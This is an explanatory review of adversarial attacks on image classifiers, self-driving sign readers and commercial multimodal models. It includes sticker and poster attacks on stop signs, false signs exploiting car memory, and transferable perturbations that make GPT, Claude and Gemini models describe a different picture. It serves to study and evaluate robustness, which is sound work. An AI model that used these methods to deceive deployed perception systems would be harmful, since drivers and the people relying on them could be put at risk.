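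The objection about forced choices is more serious for the 60% figure. Participants had no button for "none of these", and the nine categories are so different that a hint of whiskers might be enough to make someone choose "cat". Dujmović's experiment shows that agreement can disappear when the alternatives are similar. When Gaziv's team started from random noise instead of a photograph, people chose the target 70% of the time, more often than with photographs, yet the team admits that for some categories these pictures were often unconvincing. A high rate of target answers therefore doesn't show that people saw the target animal.

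But forced choice can't easily explain the 90%. In the experiments with evolved patterns, no answer was right, so people had to guess. Here the original animal was always among the nine options, and people could have kept choosing it, as they did when the perturbation came from an ordinary network. At the very least, the new perturbations removed or outweighed what people used to recognise the animal. To show that they also made the picture look like another animal, a test would need to let people name what they see in their own words, or choose between "cat", "fox" and "raccoon".

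The similarity also depends on how the network was trained. Training budgets of 1 and 10 both produced perturbations that affected people less. When the team limited the change to each individual value during training, instead of the straight-line length of the whole change, the perturbations were much less effective at steering people to a chosen category. All of the networks were also ResNet-50s, so these results don't show that robustness in general makes a network see as people do.

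Researchers can calculate a network's gradients exactly, but they can't do this for a person, so they have to use perturbations made for a network and hope that they transfer. A seven-step attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network to 50.0% when it used the network's own gradients, but only to 64.2% when it used gradients from a similar copy. Smaller changes might mislead people if they were made using a network closer to human vision, so these experiments only set a lower limit on how easily people can be misled.

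## Altered traffic signs and unknown objects: reliability in use

In most of the attacks described so far, researchers changed the numbers in an image file. Someone who wants to mislead a car's camera has to change an object in front of it, and the change has to work at many distances and angles and in different light. It also has to be large enough for the camera to detect, which rules out anything as faint as the change to the panda.

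### Stickers on a stop sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) attached stickers and printed posters to road signs and tested the altered signs on two classifiers they had built. They trained one to recognize 17 common types of American sign, and it was 91% accurate on its test set. They trained the other on German signs, with American stop signs substituted for the German ones, and it was 95.7% accurate.

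In the stationary test, the team photographed each sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They used the widest angles only at 5 feet, and beyond 20 feet they photographed the sign only head-on. In the drive-by test, they filmed the sign with a smartphone mounted on a car, starting about 250 feet away and stopping once the car had passed the sign. The car drove along a straight track at no more than 20 miles an hour, and the team ran the classifier on every tenth frame.

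Each alteration aimed at one particular wrong label. The success rate is

(positions where the clean sign gets the right label and the altered sign gets the chosen wrong one) / (positions where the clean sign gets the right label)

The denominator excludes positions from which the classifier misreads even a clean sign, so ordinary mistakes don't count as successes for the attack. The numerator counts only cases where the classifier gives the label the attacker chose. If the classifier read an altered stop sign as "yield", the attack counted as a failure, although the classifier had still missed a stop sign.

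| Altered object | Chosen wrong label | Stationary test | Drive-by test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign under a poster, American classifier | speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Stop sign with graffiti-like lettering, American classifier | speed limit 45 | 10 of 15 | not tested |
| Stop sign with black and white stickers, American classifier | speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Stop sign with similar stickers, German classifier | speed limit 80 | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |
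| Microwave with one sticker, Inception-v3 network | phone | 9 of 10 | not tested |

These high rates came from a set-up that favoured the attackers. They knew every weight in the classifiers, and they cropped each picture by hand so that the sign sat in the frame as it had when they designed the stickers. With a looser, partly random crop, the stickers produced the chosen label 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. The classifiers still gave some wrong label 90% and 100% of the time, respectively.

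The classifiers were also small. IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017) said that the team had trained them on only about 4,500 signs, and that the classifiers in self-driving cars would probably be more robust. The car in the drive-by test only carried the phone, and its own electronics were not used.

### From a classifier to a car

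Before a car can read a sign, an object detector has to find it in the scene. In October 2017, the reply *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* reported that the altered signs didn't fool standard detectors. Eykholt and colleagues answered that they had studied classifiers, and that an improved version of their method did mislead a detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a similar exchange from 2017, in which one group argued that physical attacks would rarely survive realistic changes of view and others soon produced some that did.

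Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) were the first to report fooling a car on sale, in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*. They altered speed-limit signs because most commercial sign readers at the time recognised only those. They could see the car's final reading but couldn't inspect its classifier, so they designed the signs to fool their own classifiers and relied on the attack transferring to the car's. They expected fewer than 5% of the signs to work. They reported that some fooled the car consistently as it drove past. This shows that such an attack can work on one car, but not how often it would work on others.

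*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested attacks from earlier papers on four car models, in 30 combinations with three runs each. Two of the 30 worked, a success rate of 6.7%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers.

The study doesn't repeat the stop-sign experiment, because its attacks were meant to hide a sign from the car rather than turn it into a different sign, and it used the later version of Eykholt's method, made for detectors. Three runs are also few, since an attack that works on a third of drives would fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. Still, the gap between 6.7% and 51.6% is too wide to attribute to chance. UC Irvine (2025), where the researchers work, announced the study by saying that stickers can make cars miss real signs or see signs that aren't there, a summary that leaves out the failure of most attempts.

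Some sign classifiers are still easy to fool. Automotive Testing Technology International reports on a method that makes altered signs look naturally worn, which had near-perfect success against small convolutional networks such as ResNet-18 and also worked against transformers. Attacks on the road had a low success rate partly because the attackers no longer knew the weights, so the attack had to transfer to an unfamiliar network, and partly because of what a car does with its readings.

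Eykholt and colleagues had expected a car to take a majority vote over many frames. Under that rule, misleading 85% of the frames is plenty. But three of the four cars in the 2024 study keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. Suppose a car films a sign in 20 frames and needs to detect it in only one of them. If a sticker hides the sign in 90% of frames, and the frames are independent, it hides the sign for the whole drive with a probability of only

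0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

Now suppose someone puts up an object that the detector mistakes for a sign in just 10% of frames. The car will register a false sign with a probability of

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Successive frames look much alike, so the true figures would be closer to 90% and 10%, but the direction of the effect would be the same. This kind of memory protects a car against hidden signs and makes it more vulnerable to false ones.

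*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested posters of false signs on two commercial cars. The team drove past each poster ten times on a sunny afternoon and cleared the car's memory between drives. In 97% of the drives, the car's display showed a speed limit of 5 km/h or a warning of children crossing. Of 121 people surveyed, 21% thought the false sign was real, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. The attack's designers reported the 97% figure, which measures what the display showed, not how often the cars braked suddenly.

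The same study shows how strongly transfer depends on the attack. In simulated scenes, an older attack designed for one detector made that detector detect a stop sign 98.6% of the time, but it succeeded only 0.5% to 20.4% of the time on seven others. The new attack's success rate averaged 82.7% across all eight. The low success rate in the 2024 study may therefore be due as much to the attacks available then as to any lasting robustness of the cars.

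### Objects that have no label

A classifier can also receive an image of an object that belongs to none of its categories. One might hope that its confidence would then be low enough to show that the object is unknown.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested this with ImageNet-O, a companion to ImageNet-A. They started from ImageNet-22K, which has thousands more categories, and removed every image that belonged to the usual 1,000 categories. From the rest they kept pictures that a ResNet-50 labelled with high confidence anyway, then chose 2,000 clear ones by hand. The set includes *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which has no label of its own but looks somewhat like "triceratops", which does.

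The test mixes these pictures with ordinary validation pictures of listed objects, 10,000 of them assuming 50 for each of the 200 categories used. To compute the score, we sort all 12,000 pictures from lowest confidence to highest and flag them as unknown one by one in that order. At each point, precision is the share of flagged pictures that really are unknown, and recall is the share of all unknown pictures flagged so far. The score is the area under the curve of precision against recall, or roughly the average precision as recall rises from 0 to 100%.

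A perfect ordering scores 100%, and a random one scores 2,000/12,000, or 16.67%, because a sixth of the flagged pictures will be unknown wherever the flagging stops. The worst ordering, with every unknown picture at the confident end, would score about 9%.

ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, so using its confidence to spot unknown objects was no better than ranking the pictures at random. A low score was expected because this design was used to select the pictures. But DenseNet-121 did no better, at 16.1%, and ResNet-152 reached only 18.0%. The transformer DeiT-base scored highest of the networks tested, at 24.8%. Three other ways of spotting unknown objects didn't help much either, and a network with an extra branch trained to estimate its own confidence scored 14.3%.

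Confidence can still help identify unknown objects. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a strong baseline on earlier tests and say that unknown objects usually get lower confidence than known ones. They searched for exceptions and found clear, unaltered ones that carry over to other networks, but their result doesn't show how common these exceptions are.

These scores date from 2021 and don't describe current detectors of unknown objects. A high score today could also be misleading. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the test, which takes its pictures from ImageNet-22K, becomes trivial for models trained on that dataset, and a model trained on captioned web pictures may have learned the names of many of these objects.

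### Answering only when confident

A common safeguard, called abstaining, is to let a classifier answer only when its confidence is above some threshold. Otherwise, the picture goes to a person or the car slows down. This works to the extent that right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. Hendrycks and colleagues measure this tendency by plotting accuracy against the response rate, the share of pictures that the classifier answers. At a response rate of 10%, they count only the most confident tenth of its answers.

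The safeguard fails on objects like those in ImageNet-O. Suppose a camera meets 1,000 listed objects and 50 unlisted ones, and the classifier abstains on the least confident fifth. If it is as confident about unlisted objects as about listed ones, it abstains on about 200 listed objects and 10 unlisted ones. It still labels the other 40 unlisted objects, always wrongly, and they make up 4.8% of its answers, the same share as without abstaining.

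A confidence threshold would have caught only some of the misread stop signs. With the black and white stickers, the American classifier's confidence in "speed limit 45" ranged from 37% to 79%, so a threshold of 90% would have blocked all of those readings. But the German classifier's confidence in "speed limit 80" was above 90% from 8 of the 15 positions. The same threshold would also have missed the dragonfly, which the ResNet-50 classified as "manhole cover" with 99% confidence.

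Users can only choose a sensible threshold if they know what the percentages mean. A classifier is calibrated if 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Calibration is useful, but it isn't enough for deciding when the classifier should abstain. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet users can't tell from its confidence which answers to reject.

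Calibration also depends on which pictures the classifier is tested on. If a classifier gets 2% of ImageNet-A right, it can be calibrated on those photographs only if its confidence on them averages 2%. Someone who has checked its calibration on ordinary photographs knows very little about whether it will be calibrated on these.

### What an average conceals

Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on ordinary pictures and 2% accurate on hard ones, roughly what DenseNet-121 managed on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on ImageNet-A. If 1% of the pictures it meets are hard, its overall accuracy is

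0.99 × 90% + 0.01 × 2% ≈ 89.1%

Failing on nearly all the hard pictures lowers the overall score by less than one point, about as much as chance alone typically moves it in a test of 1,000 pictures. A new version that got 91% of the ordinary pictures right and none of the hard ones would score 90.1%, and its makers could honestly report an improvement.

| Share of hard pictures | Overall accuracy |
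|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 89.1% |
| 10% | 81.2% |
| 50% | 46.0% |
| 100% | 2.0% |

The 1% share of hard pictures is an assumption. Hendrycks and colleagues found their hard pictures by looking for failures, so a classifier might well be more than 2% accurate in fog or low sun. But the share of hard pictures depends on where someone uses the classifier, and it can't be determined in advance from a test score. A person who successfully alters a sign makes nearly every picture of that sign hard, and an unusual street can have the same effect without anyone intending it.

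The average also doesn't measure whether errors cluster. If a car misreads one frame in ten at random, it can use the other nine to correct the error, but it can't do this if it misreads every frame of one sign. Other cars with the same software will probably misread that sign too.

Anyone who relies on a classifier should therefore ask for its accuracy in each condition separately, and for the number of pictures each figure is based on. In the tests of false signs, the posters fooled the researchers' own detectors in 83.3% of frames overall, but the rate was 98.8% for the speed limit on a cloudy day and 47.8% for the stop sign at night. For a car, the figures should cover whole encounters with a sign as well as single frames, because the two rates can be as far apart as 90% and 12%.

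The lowest of these figures matters more than the average when one bad condition can persist. If someone might have a reason to attack the system, the user also needs to know its robust accuracy, and the perturbation budget and attacks used to measure it. Stickers fall outside the usual budgets, so physical alterations need separate tests.

Evaluations should also report calibration separately for each condition, along with the rate of confident wrong answers at the threshold the user intends to apply. Suppose two classifiers each get 900 of 1,000 pictures right. If they answer only when their confidence is at least 90%, one answers 800 pictures and gets 8 wrong, while the other answers 950 and gets 60 wrong. The second makes more than seven times as many confident mistakes, despite having the same overall accuracy. The test should include objects that aren't on the classifier's list of labels,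 because a test with only listed objects can't measure how often the classifier confidently names something it has no label for.

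## Multimodal models that describe the wrong picture

Unlike a plain classifier, a multimodal model can explain what a dragonfly is and how it differs from a manhole cover. GPT-4o also classified about 82% of ImageNet photographs correctly, judged by the corrected labels. But in tests from 2026, faint changes to a photograph still made leading models describe a different picture. Similar models also miscount an animal's legs in images without such changes.

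### How a picture reaches the language model

Most multimodal models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a projection layer converts these lists into the form a language model uses for words. The language model takes the converted picture and the user's question and writes an answer, one word or piece of a word at a time.

Researchers often study this design in LLaVA, an open model. Its encoder, taken from the caption-trained model CLIP, cuts a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 squares and computes a list of numbers for each. LLaVA's standard training leaves the encoder unchanged. It first adjusts the projection layer on pictures paired with text, then adjusts the projection layer and the language model together on instructions and questions about pictures.

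The language model therefore never receives the pixels. Suppose an encoder summarised every picture in two numbers, with (1, 0) for a typical parrot and (0, 1) for a typical bowl of fruit. If a faint change to a parrot photograph moves its numbers to (0.3, 0.95), the language model receives numbers very close to those for a bowl of fruit. It may have learned a great deal about parrots, but little in its input indicates one.

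There is also reason to expect encoders to be this sensitive. CLIP's training rewards any pattern that helps match pictures with captions, so its encoder may rely on non-robust features, as classifiers do.

### Five commercial models

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2026 test of three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The team paired each of 1,000 photographs with an unrelated target photograph, then altered the first so that a model would describe the second. Because the companies don't release their models' weights, the team altered the photographs using open models and relied on the alterations transferring to the closed ones. Szegedy and colleagues first found this kind of transfer in small networks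 that read digits.

Each pixel value could change by at most 16 of the 255 brightness steps, about 16 times the change to the panda. Someone looking closely may notice a change of that size, but people in Veerabadran's tests still named such pictures with few errors.

The models had to describe each picture in no more than 25 words. GPT-4o then rated the similarity between a model's description of the altered picture and the same model's description of the target, from 0 to 1. The team counted a rating of 0.5 or more as a success, taking it to mean that the two descriptions had the same subject. The table also shows the better result from two earlier attacks on the same pairs.

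| Model | Described the target | Better of two earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 71.3% |

The new attack averages 66.7%, and coincidence can explain very little of that. When the team tried a much weaker attack on six slightly older commercial models, the descriptions reached the 0.5 threshold only 0.1% of the time, so descriptions of two unrelated pictures are hardly ever that similar.

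In the remaining third of cases, the models may still have described the picture incorrectly. As in the tests with stickers on stop signs, an attack counts as a failure if the model gives a wrong answer other than the one the attacker wanted.

### How wrong the descriptions are

The success rate depends heavily on the threshold researchers set. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) used a different attack with the same budget on 100 pairs per model and counted a rating of 0.3 as a success. They also report the same results under stricter thresholds.

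| Model | 0.3 or more | 0.5 or more | 0.7 or more | 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 69% | 45% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% | 59% | 40% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 31% | 11% | 7% |

To check the automatic ratings, three people judged 300 descriptions from another version of the attack without knowing how GPT-4o had rated them. Their majority verdict agreed with the automatic verdict at the 0.3 threshold on 93.7% of the descriptions. They counted 77.7% as matching the target, and the automatic method counted 79.3%. If people's judgments are close to the 0.3 threshold, then Jia's threshold of 0.5 is fairly strict, and people might have counted more than 66.7% of those attacks as successes.

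However, the descriptions often match the target only loosely, naming its subject or one part of it and getting other details wrong. Each target in the smaller study had three keywords. GPT-5 mentioned or implied at least one in 91% of its descriptions, but all three in only 22%.

The size of the change matters even more than the threshold. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy halved the budget to 8 steps, the rate for GPT-5 fell from 97% to 82%, and at 4 steps it was 26%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 70% to at most 5%, and then to 1%. The models may still have described the pictures wrongly at these smaller budgets, since making a model describe one particular scene is harder than causing just any mistake. But the results do not show that an attacker without a commercial model's weights can control its descriptions with changes as faint as the one to the panda.

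### Whether newer models resist better

Jia's team also ran their attack on the previous generation of models, using the same 1,000 pairs. It succeeded 69.6% of the time on GPT-5.5, 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The rates are about 7 to 14 points lower for the newer GPT and Claude models, but nearly 4 points higher for the newer Gemini model. Chance can move each figure by about 3 points, so two of the companies have made limited progress.

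*On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger improvement. The team's attack succeeded on about 72% of pairs for both GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, but on 49.5% for GPT-5 mini and 34.6% for GPT-5 nano. They concluded that the GPT-5 series is more robust. On a smaller set of pairs, the attack succeeded on 56.4% for GPT-5.4 and 45.2% for GPT-5.5, so robustness within the series doesn't simply increase with each release.

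We can learn less about vision from this evidence than it seems. Ren and colleagues changed each photograph's pixel values by at most 2 steps and replaced one word of its caption, then asked each model whether the two matched. They counted any answer of "mismatch" as a successful attack. But if the new word makes the caption false, "mismatch" is the right answer. The count also includes any pairs that a model would have rejected before the changes.

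The caption may well have mattered more than the picture. In one of the team's tests on a smaller model that matches pictures with text, replacing only a word succeeded 29.2% of the time, while altering only the picture succeeded 8.3% of the time. The lower rates for GPT-5 may therefore be partly due to how strictly each model evaluates captions.

Comparisons between companies are no more reliable. The GPT models were the hardest to mislead in Jia's test, but GPT-5 was the easiest in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's. Differences in model versions could explain some of this. But both teams ran the same earlier attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded 47.4% of the time in Jia's study and 20% in the other, even though the second team used the more lenient threshold. The two teams made their altered pictures with different sets of open models, and one set may have been more similar to Claude's encoder.

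A low success rate can therefore mean that a model is robust, or only that the attacker's models were unlike it. For example, someone who had tried only the two earlier attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna would have put its failure rate at 25%, less than half the rate the new attack achieved.

### Giving the model a sturdier encoder

If the encoder passes on its weaknesses, replacing it should help. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) built versions of LLaVA with different encoders and attacked them with full knowledge of the weights. They scored the descriptions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions of the same picture. The scores below are for 500 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

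| Encoder | Unaltered pictures | Changes of up to 4 steps | Changes of up to 8 steps, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 121.3 | 12.9 | 1.6 |
| CLIP with adversarial training added afterwards | 108.7 | 67.2 | 17.9 |
| Classifier adversarially trained on ImageNet alone | 77.3 | 53.5 | 11.3 |
| Adversarially trained from the start on web pictures with captions | 122.7 | 109.7 | 57.2 |

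With the standard encoder, the descriptions were almost worthless under the strongest attack. With the best encoder, the model kept nearly half of its score and described unaltered pictures as well as it did with standard CLIP. This is a better trade-off between robustness and accuracy than Mądry and colleagues got on CIFAR-10. The best encoder is larger than the standard one, but a version of the standard size scored 53.1 under the strongest attack, so size isn't the main reason for the robustness.

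The kind of training data seems to matter a great deal. The encoder trained on ImageNet alone had learned to resist perturbations, but it gave the language model much less useful information, even about unaltered pictures. Malik and colleagues conclude that an encoder needs large-scale adversarial training on pictures and text together.

Training the language model was no substitute for making the encoder robust. When the team kept the standard encoder and trained the rest of LLaVA on perturbed pictures, its average caption score on unaltered pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its score under the strongest attack was zero. The same training helped a little when the encoder was already robust, raising the average caption score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and accuracy on questions about pictures from 25.9% to 30.2%.

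These results are for one small open model, and even its best version lost more than half of its caption score under the strongest attack. We can't infer from them how much a robust encoder would help a commercial model, but they show that the same general design can be much less fragile than it usually is.

### A wolf with five legs

Models also make mistakes on pictures without adversarial perturbations. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), researchers added a leg to pictures of animals, so that a bird had three legs or a mammal five, and asked five models to count the legs. The extra leg is plain to see, but the models were right 2.12% of the time on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was never right.

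The study concludes that the models answer mostly from memory. They have learned that birds have two legs and mammals four, and they give those numbers without properly checking the picture. The models also did poorly on altered logos and flags. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 2% on the logos, which included those of shoe and car brands, and about 10% on the flags, where it had to count stars or stripes.

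Poor visual perception is another possible explanation. The models did slightly worse on birds than on mammals, and according to the study, birds' legs are thinner and may be harder to detect. But the models scored only around 1% on birds and not much more on mammals, so the difference is too small to settle whether perception is the cause.

*BaseRSI* (2026) includes results for newer models on one of these pictures, a wolf with five legs. Of the commercial models tested, only OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra counted five, which it did in all three runs. The other commercial models answered four in all 18 of their runs. The error therefore persists in some newer models, though one picture isn't enough to estimate how often they fail on altered animals.

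The open model that the study started from answered four in all ten runs and called the wolf "a normal walking dog". It listed the legs as a trailing hind leg, a standing hind leg, a standing front leg and an extended front leg. The list leaves out a leg, even though its detail suggests careful looking. A model's detailed account of its count is therefore weak evidence that the count is correct.

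An improved version of the same model correctly answered that there were five legs in all seven runs. In five of those runs, its reasoning started from the request to count the legs without assuming the typical number. Versions improved by other methods gave the right answer in 6 of 31 runs.

### A faulty input or a faulty concept

A model could describe a picture wrongly because its visual input is faulty or because its concept is. In the first case, the model has a sound concept of a parrot, but its encoder has produced numbers that fit a bowl of fruit. A person wearing distorting glasses might make the same kind of mistake. In the second case, the encoder's numbers are good enough, but the model sorts things into "parrot" and "not parrot" on the wrong grounds.

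Several observations would help to tell them apart:

| What to check | Expected if the input is faulty | Expected if the concept is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder's numbers for the picture | They resemble those for a different kind of thing | They resemble those for the right kind of thing |
| The same scene described in words | The model identifies it correctly | The model makes a related mistake |
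| The same language model with better visual input | Most of the errors disappear | Most of the errors remain |
| Further questions about the picture | The answers would be right if the picture showed what the model named | The answers are wrong even for the thing it named |

When a model misdescribes a perturbed picture, most of the available evidence suggests that the fault lies in the input to its language model. Malik and colleagues compared LLaVA's internal numbers for an attacked picture with those for the original, using a similarity score on which 1 means that they point in the same direction. With the standard encoder, the similarity was 0.53. Adding random noise to the attacked picture raised it to 0.71 and greatly improved the descriptions, to about the level of the models with robust encoders. The language model had not changed, so it could describe the scene once the noise had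 partly undone the damage to its input.

This is cleaner evidence than the comparison between encoders, which required retraining the projection layer and the language model for each new encoder. The team tested the defence against attackers who expected some noise, but says it doesn't protect against one who knows the whole system and adapts to it.

Changes on the language side helped much less. Warning LLaVA in the prompt that someone might have altered the picture, or certainly had, brought only marginal gains with the standard encoder. In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests, giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 extra time to reason reduced the attack's success only from 64% to 60%, which could easily be chance with 100 pairs. One would expect such small gains if the information about the original scene is largely lost before the language model starts work.

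In a model like LLaVA, the language model receives the picture only through the encoder's numbers, so an altered picture can change the description only if it changes those numbers. The change may be so large that any good language model would describe the wrong scene, or it may be modest and this language model is too sensitive to it. To tell which, we would need to compare the similarity of 0.53 with the similarity between two unrelated photographs. If unrelated photographs also score about 0.5, the encoder has practically lost the original scene. If they score close to 0, the encoder's numbers still contain much of the scene and the language model has failed to use it.

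The comparison with distorting glasses also makes the line between input and concept look clearer than it is. CLIP's encoder learned from captions, so it starts sorting pictures into kinds before the language model receives anything. If we count that sorting as part of the model's concept of a parrot, a faulty encoder makes the concept partly faulty, even when every statement the model can generate about parrots is true.

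The five-legged wolf doesn't fit either diagnosis neatly. The belief that wolves have four legs is correct and part of any good concept of a wolf. The improved version's seven right answers suggest that the encoder can pass on enough information to find the fifth leg. If so, the main fault is that the models' answers rely more on learned facts about wolves than on the picture. But if the encoder passes on little information about the fifth leg, "four" is a reasonable guess, and the input is at least partly to blame.

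Two experiments could separate these possibilities. Researchers could train a simple classifier on the encoder's output to distinguish four-legged from five-legged animals. If it succeeded on pictures for which the full model still answered "four", the language model had received the information but not used it. Researchers could also show the models an invented creature whose five legs were as large and clear as the wolf's. Such a creature has no usual number of legs, so a model that answered "five" for it and "four" for the wolf would be detecting the legs well enough but relying too much on a learned association between wolves and four legs.

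## Does a strange error show that a concept is missing?

Asking whether a model's input or its concept is at fault takes for granted that errors can reveal a missing concept at all. The dragonfly read as a manhole cover persuades many people that they can. The reasoning behind that reaction has three steps:

1. Anyone who has the concept of a dragonfly recognises clear cases of dragonflies.
2. The classifier fails on clear cases.
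3. So the classifier doesn't have the concept.

Goodfellow and colleagues made an early form of this argument when they claimed that classifiers are "not learning the true underlying concepts". They compared such a classifier to a Potemkin village, a row of painted fronts with no houses behind them. In their view, the classifier works well on naturally occurring pictures, but its errors on inputs that almost never appear in ordinary data reveal that it lacks the concepts.

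Later in the same paper, they qualify this criticism. The universal approximation theorem shows that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any function as closely as we like if the layer has enough units. So a deep network, unlike a plain weighted sum, can at least represent a function that resists these attacks, but ordinary training doesn't require that resistance. Their criticism is therefore about the functions that ordinary training finds, and a differently trained network might still have the concept.

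### Always or usually?

The argument depends largely on how often step 1 requires someone to succeed. If they must always succeed, hardly anyone has any concepts, since even careful people sometimes misread a clear picture. If they only have to succeed usually, the classifier meets the requirement, because it gets most ordinary photographs right. Hendrycks and colleagues kept only 80 of 81,413 dragonfly pictures.

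A more plausible, intermediate version of the claim is that someone who has a concept doesn't fail on a whole group of clear cases. DenseNet-121's 2% accuracy on ImageNet-A looks like such a failure, since the images were filtered using other networks. But people have systematic blind spots too. Most of us are slow to recognise a familiar face upside down, and nobody concludes that we don't know what a face is. We can at least say what makes that task hard, but we can't do the same for the dragonfly, which is a large part of why the error seems so damning.

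### What a test lets a system show

The argument also relies on an inference from what the classifier did to what it can do. Psychologists call the first performance and the second competence. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* gives an extreme example: if something blocks a person's view of a page, their failure to read it doesn't show that they can't read.

Firestone, who ran the guessing experiments with Zhou, has applied the distinction to machines. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* summarises his argument that a score may not reflect underlying competence, because researchers don't give people and machines the same task in the same way. The panda is an obvious case, because GoogLeNet received the whole change to the image, which was too small for people to see.

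People could use the distinction to excuse any failure, so it needs a rule. A reasonable one is that anyone who blames an error on the conditions should name the condition, remove it and see whether the error goes away. Li and colleagues tested background this way by giving EfficientNet-B7 only boxes cut from each ImageNet-A photograph. Most of its errors remained. Some went away, so in those cases the surroundings had kept the network from using what it had learned about the object.

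A strange error could also come from early visual processing. *MAME*, a study comparing people with neural networks, found that the two matched well on high-level features but differed in low-level processing. It suggests that this is partly because the first filters in a ResNet-50 cover only 7 by 7 pixels and lack coarse patterns. Such a network might have a fairly good concept but apply it to poorly processed input, much as a multimodal model can describe the wrong picture because its encoder passed on the wrong numbers.

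### Clear to whom?

"Clear" in the first two steps means clear to people, and Ilyas and colleagues would object to that standard. They hold that non-robust features are real, because they help to predict the label, and that they fail only the human standard. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), Zack Davis compares this view to saying that if a program passes its tests but the tests didn't imply the behaviour we wanted, the fault is ours.

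That seems right about the data, but it doesn't give the classifier the concept. A vending machine that checks coins only by weight relies on a real property of coins, and it will accept a metal disc of the same weight. We wouldn't say that the machine has its own, equally good idea of money. "Dragonfly" is a human word for a kind of insect, and a classifier can pick up real patterns that go with dragonflies without grasping that kind. The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues do count against the Potemkin comparison, because the classifier has learned something real about the images, even if it hasn't learned the concept.

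The philosopher Cameron Buckner has suggested that some of these patterns may be artefacts that still carry information. An artefact in this sense arises partly from the thing observed and partly from how the system processes it. For example, a siren seems to fall in pitch as it passes, although the note it emits doesn't drop. A listener can use the change in pitch to tell that the ambulance has gone by, but would make odd mistakes if they took it for a property of the siren.

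If some non-robust features are like this, we can't tell from a strange error whether to work out how the pattern arises and correct for it, or train the network to ignore it. The experiments with altered labels can't settle this either, because they show that a pattern predicts the label but not where the pattern comes from.

### Having part of a concept

Step 3 treats a concept as something one either has or lacks. Robbins, in *AI's vision problem*, points out that some errors are further off than others. A system that relies on shape might mistake a hairless Sphynx cat for a tiger, while one that relies on surface texture might mistake it for an elephant. Both systems are wrong, but the first seems to have more of the concept of a cat.

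Robbins traces the difference to training. A classifier needs only the visual patterns that lead to the right label, whereas a person who learns what an elephant is connects it with animals, sizes and habitats. Having a concept would then be a matter of degree in several respects. A network could accurately tell dragonflies from other things in ordinary photographs, yet have no information about whether dragonflies are more like bees or manhole covers.

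Researchers can measure this second part separately by testing which things a system treats as alike. In an odd-one-out task, people see three pictures and choose the one that is least like the other two. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) used the task to score networks by how often their choice matches people's. Researchers work out a network's choice from the list of numbers it computes for each picture. For each pair of pictures, they multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The pair with the highest total counts as the most similar, and the third picture is the odd one out.

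Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because they respond more to superficial features such as background colour and texture.

### Teaching models which things are alike

Google DeepMind and several universities and institutes tried to bring models' similarity judgements closer to people's. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, started from THINGS, a public collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out answers from 12,340 people. The answers cover 1,854 objects, with only one photograph of each. Lampinen and Greff explain that a powerful model trained directly on so few pictures would overfit to them and forget many of its earlier skills.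 The team therefore took a detour:

1. Take a large model already trained on pictures with captions, keep its weights fixed, and train a small layer on top until the similarities match people's answers. This model is the teacher.
2. Run the teacher on the ImageNet training photographs, group them into 500 clusters, and draw ten million triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher's answers form a new dataset, AligNet.
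3. Adjust the weights of other models, the students, so that their similarities match the teacher's, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

The teacher's answers are percentages, so a student can also learn which triplets divide people. Suppose a student's similarity totals are 3 for fox and starfish, 2 for fox and cat, and 1 for cat and starfish. Leaving aside a scaling constant, softmax turns these into 67%, 24% and 9%, and the cat is the odd one out. Suppose the teacher gives the same pairs 10%, 80% and 10%. The loss is the sum over the three pairs of

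p × ln(p / q)

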